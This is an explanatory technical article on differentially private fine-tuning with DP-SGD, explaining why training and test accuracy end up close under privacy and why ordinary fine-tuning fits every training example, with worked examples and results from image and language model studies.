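# Why private fine-tuning of large pretrained models gives similar training and test accuracy

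## How does private fine-tuning work, and what is being measured?

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on a smaller one for a particular task. After ordinary fine-tuning, a large model usually gets every training example right but does worse on new examples. Under DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training with a formal privacy guarantee, the same model gets fewer training examples right, and its accuracy on new examples is about the same as on the training examples. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) reported both patterns in image classifiers in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*.

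### Accuracy, fit and the gap

Training accuracy is the share of its training examples that a model gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples from the same source that the developer held back from training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A model with 100% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy has a gap of 30 percentage points, and one with 66% and 65% has a gap of one point. The gap does not measure how good the model is. Random guessing among ten equally common classes has a gap near zero because it scores about 10% on both sets.

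Most large networks are overparameterised, which means they have enough adjustable parameters (weights) to fit any labelling of their training set, even a meaningless one. A model interpolates when it fits every training example, giving it a training accuracy of about 100%. Part of that fit may be memorisation, meaning the model gets an example right only because that example was in the training set.

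Regularisation is anything in training that limits how closely a model fits its training set. It is explicit if the developer added it for that purpose, and implicit if it is a by-product of something else. Underfitting is the failure to learn patterns in the data that the model could represent. Both can result in low training accuracy, so they are hard to tell apart from training accuracy alone.

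### The guarantee

A trained model can reveal facts about its training data. In a membership inference attack, for instance, someone with access to the model tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work by limiting how much one example can change the result of training.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the work that brought DP-SGD to deep networks, use the following definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outcomes,

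Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The outcome is the trained model, and the probability is over the random choices made during training. S can be any collection of models, such as all those that classify a particular photograph correctly. Changing one record can raise the probability that the trained model is in S to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small amount δ. The inequality holds with D and D′ swapped, so it also limits how far the probability can fall.

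The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The factor e^ε grows quickly with ε. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without a given record could reach about 2.7 in 10,000 with it. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the same outcome could reach roughly 30%. These are worst-case limits, and actual training runs may leak far less. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) note in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners have relaxed this to 10 or less. Ordinary training has no such bound, which researchers write as ε = ∞.

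The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because the definition permits a procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ. Such a procedure would expose δn records on average.

"Neighbouring" has more than one meaning, and the choice changes ε and δ. Under add/remove, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, D′ is D with one record swapped for any other. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) has a replace-one guarantee of at worst (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). A budget of (1, 0.00001) becomes about (2, 0.000037). Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, show that calculating the replace-one guarantee directly for DP-SGD gives a tighter figure than this conversion. They also fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures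 and attacked it by swapping one record for another. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε but was consistent with the replace-one ε. Most software libraries report the add/remove figure, as do Tobaben and colleagues.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in many small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of the model's error on a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. SGD then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It does not limit how much a single unusual example can change the weights.

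DP-SGD limits that pull and then hides what remains of it. It first draws a batch at random, including each training example independently with probability q, the sampling rate. For every example i in the batch it computes a separate gradient gᵢ. If that gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C without changing its direction; shorter gradients stay as they are. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum (σ is the noise multiplier), divides by the expected batch size B, and takes a step whose size depends on the learning rate η:

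θ′ = θ − (η / B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + σC·ξ ).

Here θ stands for the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it, ‖gᵢ‖ for the length of the gradient, and ξ for a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Take a model with only two weights, an expected batch size of three, and C = 1. Suppose the batch yields these gradients:

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
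|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |

Clipping reduces the sum of the gradients from (2.7, 3.8), almost all of it due to example 1, to (0.3, 0.6). Suppose σ = 1, so the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the draw is (0.9, −0.3). The noisy sum is (1.2, 0.3), and dividing by three gives (0.4, 0.1). At a learning rate of 0.5, the algorithm subtracts (0.2, 0.05) from the weights. Without the noise it would have subtracted (0.05, 0.1), so the noise largely determines the update in this tiny batch. In a batch of 3,000 examples with the same mix of gradients, the clipped sum would be (300, 600) but the noise would still have standard deviation 1, which is why private training works better with big batches.

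With the same numbers, removing example 1 moves the clipped sum from (0.3, 0.6) to (−0.3, −0.2), a distance of 1, which equals C. Clipping ensures that removing any one example moves the sum by at most C, and noise of standard deviation σC protects the example by blurring a shift of that size. Replacing example 1 with one whose clipped gradient points the opposite way, (−0.6, −0.8), moves the sum by 2. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) attributes the doubling under replace-one to this possible change of sign.

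### From noise and steps to a budget

Each training step reveals a little information about the examples in its batch, and this privacy loss accumulates over the run. A privacy accountant is a numerical procedure that computes an upper limit, ε, on the total loss from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. The clipping norm does not affect ε because the noise is scaled in proportion to it. A lower sampling rate reduces ε because each example is used in fewer steps, and an observer does not know which ones. At q = 0.01, a given example is used in an average of one step in 100.

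With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps and ε = 2.55 after 40,000, so four times as many steps roughly doubled ε. This matches their theory, in which ε after T steps grows as q√T / σ, up to constants and within a certain range of settings. The number of steps allowed under a fixed limit on ε therefore grows roughly as (εσ / q)². A developer with the settings above and a limit of ε = 1.26 has to stop at 10,000 steps, even if more training would improve the model. Doubling σ would allow about four times as many steps, but each step would be noisier.

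Developers usually fix the privacy budget first. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe choosing two of σ, q and T and using the accountant to calculate the third. Small datasets make this harder. If the dataset shrinks to a tenth and the batch size stays the same, q rises tenfold, and by the rough rule above the permitted number of steps falls by a factor of a hundred. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and Tobaben and colleagues used as few as a handful of training examples per class (called "shots").

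A reported ε also depends on the accounting method used to calculate it. For a dataset of a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, Ponomareva and colleagues give ε = 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after a hundred passes, using a recent method. With an older method, the same two runs have ε = 1.2 and 4.95. The values differ only because the recent method gives a tighter proven limit for the same training.

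Two common shortcuts make the reported ε too low. The standard calculation assumes Poisson sampling, the independent random sampling described above. According to Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, most practical implementations instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, then report ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Developers also commonly try many settings on the private data but count only the privacy loss from the final run. Tobaben and colleagues did use Poisson sampling, but like De and colleagues they left the privacy loss from tuning out of ε.

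### What gets trained, and whose data the guarantee covers

Private fine-tuning has two stages. First, a developer pretrains a large model without privacy protection on data treated as public, such as the labelled image collection ImageNet-21K. The pretrained model is then trained further on the sensitive dataset with DP-SGD.

The developer has to decide which weights DP-SGD may change. In an image classifier, the developer must train at least the last layer, or head, which turns the features computed by the rest of the network into class scores. The developer can also train all the weights, which number 23.5 million in the ResNet-50 that Tobaben and colleagues used and 85.8 million in their larger vision transformer.

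Adapters lie between these. An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. FiLM adapters multiply the outputs of a layer by learned scales and add learned offsets. In the ResNet-50 they have 11,648 parameters, under 0.05% of the number of pretrained weights, and Tobaben and colleagues trained them together with the head. LoRA, which is more common in language models, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, giving W′ = W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. With a rank of 8, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million.

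Training the head, or last layer, can involve more weights than LoRA. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained about 100 million weights in the last layer of a billion-parameter language model, but only 1 million with LoRA.

None of these choices changes the budget. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a work on private image generation, states a theorem that DP-SGD gives the same (ε, δ) for LoRA as for full training when C, σ, q and the number of steps are fixed. The total amount of noise does change, because every trained weight receives its own draw. With p trained weights, the noise has a typical length of σC√p, while each example's gradient still has a length of at most C. The noise length is about 108σC for 11,648 weights and about 4,850σC for 23.5 million.

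How much of the model needs training depends on how different the new task is from the pretraining data. Tobaben and colleagues measure this as transfer difficulty, the percentage of accuracy lost by training only the head instead of all the weights, without privacy: 100 × (accuracy with all weights − accuracy with head only) / accuracy with all weights. Transfer difficulty is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 7.8 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. It is 52.9 for SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers, so training only the head loses more than half of the accuracy that training all the weights would give.

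The guarantee covers only the records in the fine-tuning set. It does not protect people whose pictures or text were used in pretraining, even if the same records also appear in the fine-tuning set, because the finished model may reveal what it learned during pretraining without privacy protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by fine-tuning a language model whose pretraining data end in 2020 and testing what it learned from Wikipedia articles created later. Pretraining can also be done privately, though this is still unusual. VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, was pretrained entirely under differential privacy at ε = 2.

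Even within the fine-tuning set, the guarantee protects each record, not necessarily each person. Ramesh and colleagues protect sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long article counts as several records. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that if one user contributes up to 20 examples to a dataset with example-level protection at ε = 2, the general conversion gives that user a guarantee of only ε = 40.

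## How close are training and test accuracy under private training?

The first experiments with DP-SGD on deep networks found only a small gap between training and test accuracy. Abadi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network started from random weights, so this was not fine-tuning. Test accuracy was 90% at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, and training accuracy was close to these values. Without privacy, the gap grew with the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

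MNIST is too easy to show much of a contrast, though. The non-private version of the network reached 98.3% test accuracy after about 100 epochs, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was at most 1.7 points, even if it had every training digit right. A better test would use a task on which an ordinary model fits its training set but still gets many new examples wrong, such as fine-tuning on a handful of examples per class.

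### Fine-tuning image models on few examples

Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned their two pretrained image models, the ResNet-50 and the larger vision transformer (ViT-B), on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They varied the number of shots from 1 to 500 and the privacy budget over ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and ∞. For each combination, they trained the head alone, the head with FiLM adapters, or all the weights, and ran each experiment three times. They also used VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 image datasets with 1,000 training examples each. Its tasks range from identifying flowers to estimating an object's distance.

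They tuned each setting separately, using an automatic search that tried 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size, clipping norm and number of epochs (up to 200). They chose the combination with the highest accuracy on a held-out 30% of the training data, then used it to train a final model on all the training data. The comparison is therefore between a private and a non-private model that a developer could plausibly end up with.

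Because of this realism, the two models differ in more than clipping and noise, so the experiment establishes the pattern but does not isolate its cause. The search may have picked a different batch size or number of epochs for each model. The private runs also used a different optimiser, DP-Adam, which clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does, then passes the result to Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each weight. The non-private runs used Adam for the head and the adapters, and plain SGD for training all the weights.

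Without privacy, training accuracy was close to 100% at every number of shots, provided the model had enough trainable weights. Test accuracy depended heavily on the number of shots. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for ViT-B with FiLM adapters:

| Dataset | Shots | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.1 | 53.3 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
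| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | 10 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 31.0 |
| SVHN | 100 | 17.0 | 53.4 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 500 | 43.7 | 83.7 | 93.6 |

The non-private models classified nearly every training example correctly, so the gap between their training and test accuracy is roughly 100 minus the figure in the last column. With ten shots, the gap is about 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 69 on SVHN. With one shot on CIFAR-100, where test accuracy was 42.1%, it is about 58 points.

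At ε = 1, by contrast, training and test accuracy were almost the same regardless of the number of shots, so training accuracy was far below 100% wherever test accuracy was. Tobaben and colleagues plot the training accuracies for ViT-B but tabulate only test accuracies, so they give no exact figure for the gap.

The ε = 1 column mixes two situations that deserve separate treatment. With ten shots, the private model got 5.1% of new CIFAR-100 images right, when guessing would give 1%, and on SVHN it barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. As with random guessing, a small gap there needs little explaining. With 500 shots on CIFAR-100, however, the private model got 89.4% of new images right, within two points of the non-private model. It did about equally well on its own training images, nearly all of which the non-private model had fitted. Here privacy removed most of the gap at little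 cost in test accuracy. (The private model's small lead at ε = 8 in the same row is within the uncertainty of three runs.)

At ε = 8, the gap between training and test accuracy widened again when there were few shots per class. Training accuracy rose faster with ε than test accuracy did, so a model with ten shots per class fitted its training images much better than new ones. With more shots, test accuracy rose and the gap almost disappeared. Tobaben and colleagues treat the privacy budgets as points on a continuum that ends in interpolation at ε = ∞.

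The choice of δ probably explains little of the widening gap at few shots. The experiments used δ = 1/n, so a smaller training set had a larger δ and a looser guarantee at the same nominal ε. At a common δ of 0.00001, ε = 8 on CIFAR-100 becomes about 8.3 with 500 shots but over 12 with one shot. However, the runs labelled ε = 1 shift in the same way, to almost 2 with one shot, and their gap stayed small.

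Non-private models did not always reach 100% training accuracy either. On SVHN, they fell short when only the head was trained with more than 100 shots. SVHN has a high transfer difficulty, and the head alone could not fit thousands of digits. Its test accuracy at 500 shots was 52.6%, compared with 93.6% with FiLM adapters. Training accuracy below 100% can therefore result from having too few trainable weights for the task, as well as from private training.

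The VTAB datasets showed the same general trends, but a small gap was misleading on one of them, a set of eye scans for detecting retinopathy, a disease of the retina. When Tobaben and colleagues trained all of ViT-B's weights on it, they found that the classifiers were choosing the most common class. This gives a tiny gap, as random guessing does, but on this dataset it also gave a fairly high test accuracy, between 73.1% and 73.6% at every ε from 1 to 8.

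### Different gaps at the same privacy budget

The privacy budget alone does not determine the gap between training and test accuracy. The clearest figures come from De and colleagues, who trained a 40-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from random weights rather than fine-tuning a pretrained one. The training set was large, with 45,000 images and another 5,000 held out for validation. They started from a simple baseline and added one technique at a time, with the same budget of ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 in every run. The table gives median accuracies over five runs, in percent, and the gap between them in points.

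| Technique added | Training | Validation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, batches of 256 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 0.4 |
| Group normalisation | 67.9 | 66.3 | 1.6 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 3.4 |
| Weight standardisation | 74.7 | 71.2 | 3.5 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 79.4 | 78.4 | 1.0 |
| Averaging of weights over training | 81.5 | 79.7 | 1.8 |

Group normalisation rescales a network's internal signals and weight standardisation rescales its weights, which makes a deep network easier to train. The 16 altered copies of each training image are random crops and mirror images. DP-SGD averages their gradients before clipping, so the copies count as one example and use no extra privacy budget.

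Training and validation accuracy rose together, each by about 30 points from the first row to the last. De and colleagues found more generally that, under DP-SGD, changes that raised training accuracy usually raised accuracy on new images too. They left out weight decay and dropout, two standard forms of explicit regularisation, because each lowered both training and validation accuracy. Neither method, therefore, caused the small gaps in the table.

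The gap was largest after the change to bigger batches. In a separate experiment with a 16-layer network, it kept growing as the batch size went from 256 to 16,384, while both accuracies improved. The altered copies raised validation accuracy by 7 points and reduced the gap from 3.5 points to 1. This may be because a model has to fit many versions of each picture and gains less from the details of any one of them. The spread between runs was up to 1.3 points, so the smaller differences in the last column may be chance.

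The learning rate and noise multiplier were chosen for their accuracy on the same 5,000 validation images used to measure these gaps, which raises validation accuracy a little and makes the gaps look slightly smaller. The same architecture reaches over 95% test accuracy in ordinary training, so its non-private gap is below 5 points, and a private gap of 3.5 points is not dramatically smaller. Private and ordinary training differ most in training accuracy, which was about 75% in the private run with the 3.5-point gap.

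### Large gaps and long training

DP-SGD can also leave a sizable gap. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, trained a small network to separate two equally common classes. Ordinary SGD fitted every training record and misclassified about 37% of the comparison records. DP-SGD with σ = 2 misclassified on average 31% of the training records and 41% of the comparison records, a gap of about 11 points. Training records made up a tenth of the comparison set, so each gap would be about a ninth larger on unseen records alone.

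More noise did little to narrow the gap until it made the model nearly useless. At σ = 4 and σ = 8, the average gap was still about 10 points. At σ = 40 it fell to 3 points, but the network misclassified 45% of the training records and 48% of the comparison records, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

Khatri also trained a network for much longer, using 1,000 training records and σ = 8.5. Accuracy on new records levelled off after about 70 epochs, but training accuracy kept rising until the network had fitted the whole training set, after about 730 epochs. Ordinary SGD needed about 40 epochs to do the same. Clipping and noise therefore slowed fitting the training set far more than learning that carried over to new records, but they did not prevent a complete fit.

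It is unclear how far this applies to private fine-tuning, because Khatri states no ε for these runs, and a tight limit on ε could have ended training much earlier. The long run still shows that a small gap partway through training may not last.

### Recent measurements on language models

Measurements of both training and test accuracy for current models are hard to find. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) fine-tunes image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, and *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) fine-tunes image models and the language model RoBERTa at several privacy budgets. Both papers compare methods by test accuracy, which is the natural way to decide which method is better but does not show the gap between training and test accuracy.

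The second of these works also suggests that some published test accuracies may be too high. It could match a competing method's reported results only by tuning that method's settings on the test set, which it describes as common practice in the field. Such tuning inflates test accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy would look smaller than it is.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to a recent measurement of the gap. Noor, Lyu and Jiang used LoRA to fine-tune four language models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of three tasks. They planted email addresses and phone numbers, with preceding text, in the training set and repeated each between 1 and 50 times. They held back 1,000 similar items and, after training, measured each model's loss on both groups. The loss is lower when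 a model gives the correct text a higher probability, so a model that has memorised planted items has a lower loss on them than on the unseen ones.

The table shows the difference in loss under ordinary training, under clipping without noise, and under DP-SGD at ε = 5. For DP-SGD, it gives only the size of the difference, not its sign. The last two columns give accuracy on new examples from MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

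| Model | Loss gap, non-private | Loss gap, clipping only | Loss gap, ε = 5 | MNLI accuracy, non-private | MNLI accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.358 | 0.211 | 0.018 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.638 | 0.594 | 0.006 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.212 | 0.178 | 0.026 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

DP-SGD reduced the loss gap at least eightfold in every model. Clipping alone left most of the gap, which in Gemma-3 was slightly larger with clipping than without. The MNLI columns show how much accuracy the models lost. VaultGemma at ε = 5 did no better than guessing among three answers, so its small gap is of little interest. Gemma-2 is more informative because it kept a useful 73.8% accuracy with almost no difference in loss between planted and unseen items.

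Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs in all three conditions, which isolates the effect of clipping and noise better than the separately tuned runs of Tobaben and colleagues do. But these shared settings probably make private training look worse than it is. The batches held only 64 examples, and private training generally does better with much larger ones, so larger batches might recover some of the lost accuracy. It is unclear whether the gap between training and test accuracy would then stay as small, because it widened with batch size for De and colleagues.

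The planted items were repeated, which encourages memorisation, so the non-private loss gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary training examples that appear once. Noor and colleagues caution that larger models, or models with all their weights trained, may behave differently. The result agrees with the findings on images, but it comes from one study of small models and measures loss, while the image studies measure accuracy.

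### The pattern to explain

The evidence that training and test accuracy are close under private training is strongest for few-shot image classification with a pretrained model that has enough trainable weights. Moving from ε = ∞ (no privacy) to ε = 1 lowers training accuracy from almost 100% to about the level of test accuracy. Test accuracy also falls, but by less. On CIFAR-100, it drops by 20 points with 100 shots and by less than 2 points with 500 shots. An explanation has to account for why the model no longer fits training examples that it could fit without privacy, and why, given enough data, its accuracy on new examples falls so little.

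An explanation of the small gap between training and test accuracy also has to allow for cases where the gap is not small. The gap widens when ε is raised while the number of training examples per class stays small. It can widen at a fixed ε when larger batches let the model fit its training data better, and it can also widen if training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off.

Non-private training can also produce a small gap. On CIFAR-10 with 100 shots, the non-private ViT-B with FiLM adapters had 98.0% test accuracy, so its gap was at most 2 points. Pretraining had made the task so easy that a model could fit its training data perfectly and still make few errors on new images.

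## Why do models trained without privacy fit every training example?

Ordinary fine-tuning reaches about 100% training accuracy because the trainable weights have enough capacity to fit every training example, and gradient descent keeps changing them until they do. Both are usually true even when some of the labels are wrong.

### Capacity

Suppose a developer trains only the last layer, which receives d features for each image. For two classes, the layer computes a weighted sum of the features and picks a class by the sum's sign. Each training example is a point in d-dimensional space, and the layer is a flat boundary through the origin with one class on each side. There are 2^N ways to label N points with two classes, and the layer's capacity depends on how many of these labelings such a boundary can produce.

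Thomas Cover found the exact number in 1965. In the form given in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), it is

2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a rather weak condition, which several common kinds of random data meet with probability 1.

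*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. Each step starts with a labelling of N points that some boundary separates, and adds a new point. If the boundary can be turned until it passes through the new point without any old point changing sides, a slight tilt then puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that give rise to two is the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step gives the sum above.

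Dividing the count by 2^N gives the probability that a boundary can separate a random labelling. This equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. ViT-B passes 768 features to its last layer, so d = 768. With 1,000 training examples, separation fails only if at least 768 of 999 tosses come up heads. That is 17 standard deviations above the average of 499.5 and has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸, so the last layer alone can almost certainly fit 1,000 randomly labelled examples. With 768 examples or fewer, it can fit any labelling. The probability of fitting a random labelling falls to one half at 1,536 examples, which is 2d, and to about 10⁻²⁵ at 2,000.

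Real data depart from these assumptions in ways that can make separation harder or easier. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. But real labels are not random either, and if the pretrained features already place most cats on one side and most dogs on the other, a flat boundary may separate far more than 2d examples.

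Cover's count may help explain why a last layer trained alone stopped fitting every training example on SVHN above 100 shots in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments. SVHN has ten classes, so 100 shots are 1,000 examples, and the next setting they tried, 250 shots, is 2,500. Cover's threshold of 1,536 examples falls between the two. The match is only rough, since the count assumes two classes and random labels. But SVHN's high transfer difficulty suggests that the pretrained features carry little information about digits, which would make the labels closer to random relative to those features.

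Training all the weights removes this limit because the features can also change. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d features. Their construction places the examples along a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold just before one of them, so that the unit responds only to that example and later ones. Setting the units' outgoing weights in order then fits each example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For 1,000 examples with 768 features, this takes 2,768 weights, while ViT-B has 85.8 million. The theorem does not apply directly to ViT-B, which is a different kind of network, but the comparison gives an idea of its spare capacity.

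Small adapters may be less able to fit every training example. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) develops a theory, under simplifying assumptions, of why low-rank fine-tuning is less prone to fitting wrong labels.

### Optimisation

A model with enough capacity can fit every training example, and training finds such a fit largely because classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) shows that the gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of a margin, which is the label's score minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores. The factor 1 − p is close to zero for an example the model classifies correctly and confidently. It is always above 0.5 for an example the model gets wrong, because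 some other class has a higher probability than the label.

For a last layer with two classes, one can show that these gradients never cancel out as long as a perfect fit exists. Write the labels as yᵢ = ±1 and the features as xᵢ. The gradient of example i is −(1 − pᵢ)yᵢxᵢ. If some boundary separates the training set, there is a direction u of length 1 and a number m > 0 such that yᵢ(u · xᵢ) ≥ m for every example. Moving the weights along u therefore reduces the loss of every example at once, and

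length of the average gradient ≥ m · average of (1 − pᵢ).

When a boundary separates the training set, the average gradient can approach zero only if every pᵢ approaches 1. Without such a boundary, the gradients can balance while some examples are still misclassified, as presumably happened to the last layer on SVHN. In deep networks, the gradients can in principle cancel at a poor solution even when the training set is separable.

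Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, one of which is a cat labelled "dog". At the start, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so 1 − p is 0.5 for each photograph. The 999 correctly labelled photographs dominate the total, and the model learns to tell cats from dogs. If it later gives each correct label a probability of 0.999 and the wrong label 0.001, the factors of the correctly labelled photographs add up to 999 × 0.001 = 0.999, and the factor of the mislabelled photograph is also 0.999. If the margins have gradients of similar length, the mislabelled photograph now contributes as much to the total as all the others together.

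Changing how the model treats cats in general would not fix the error for long. The other cats would lose probability, their gradients would grow, and the change would reverse. But no other photograph opposes a change that depends on something peculiar to the mislabelled one, such as an unusual carpet. The weights keep moving in that direction until the model has memorised the wrong label. (DP-SGD weakens this persistent gradient by clipping it and adding noise.)

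Other work supports the idea that models fit shared patterns first and individual peculiarities later. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they could set how much of the useful information was specific to single examples. Raising that share from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the final gap between training and validation accuracy from 18.5 to 52.7 points. They also made the gradients of different examples more similar in magnitude during training. This had no systematic effect on the gap when they started early, but reduced it by a median of 5 to 12 points when they started later, after the model had fitted much of the data.

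### Random labels in practice

Zhang and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that networks reach a perfect fit. They replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones, leaving no relationship between inputs and labels to learn, and trained standard networks from random weights with unchanged settings. The table shows accuracies in percent without explicit regularisation.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
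|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, so even the 95.2% training accuracy in the last row means that the network fitted more than a million random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. In the first row, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90 with the same network and training method, so the gap must also depend on the data.

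Common forms of regularisation did little to prevent the fit. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels.

Li and colleagues recently observed the same behaviour in fine-tuning while studying how to find wrong labels. They fine-tuned pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with different kinds of label errors in the training set. The table gives their results, in percent, for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The third and fourth columns show how often the model's prediction differed from a training example's label.

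| Source of errors | Wrong labels | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| Random changes | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 90.6 |
| Human annotators | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 72.1 |
| Random changes | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 48.1 |

After two epochs, the model's predictions differed from about as many labels as were wrong, so it had learned the classes but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By the end of training, it had fitted nearly all of them.

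### Why a perfect fit need not ruin test accuracy

A model that fits every training example can still make few errors on new ones. The model in the first row of the last table fitted every training label it was checked on and got 98.4% of new images right. Researchers call this benign overfitting, a name from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019).

A perfect fit can be harmless if the model fits odd examples using features that few new examples share. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04, ignoring its sign, so a change to the last layer that raises one photograph's score by 1 would shift an unrelated photograph's score by only about 0.04. This is only a rough estimate, because real features are less evenly spread than random directions and many shifts can add up. Fitting rare but correctly labelled examples may even improve accuracy on similar new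 ones.

It also matters which perfect fit training reaches. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear models, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector, so it changes the weights no more than the labels require. But small weights do not reliably predict good test accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST digits before fitting them, the length of the weight vector rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that explanations based on simplicity, such as small weights, remain incomplete because no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data.

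It is less settled how much harm fitting wrong labels does. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks from random weights on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small or shallow networks became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a simpler model mathematically. In one version, stopping training early helped only if more than 26% of the labels were random, and then only by tenths of a percentage point.

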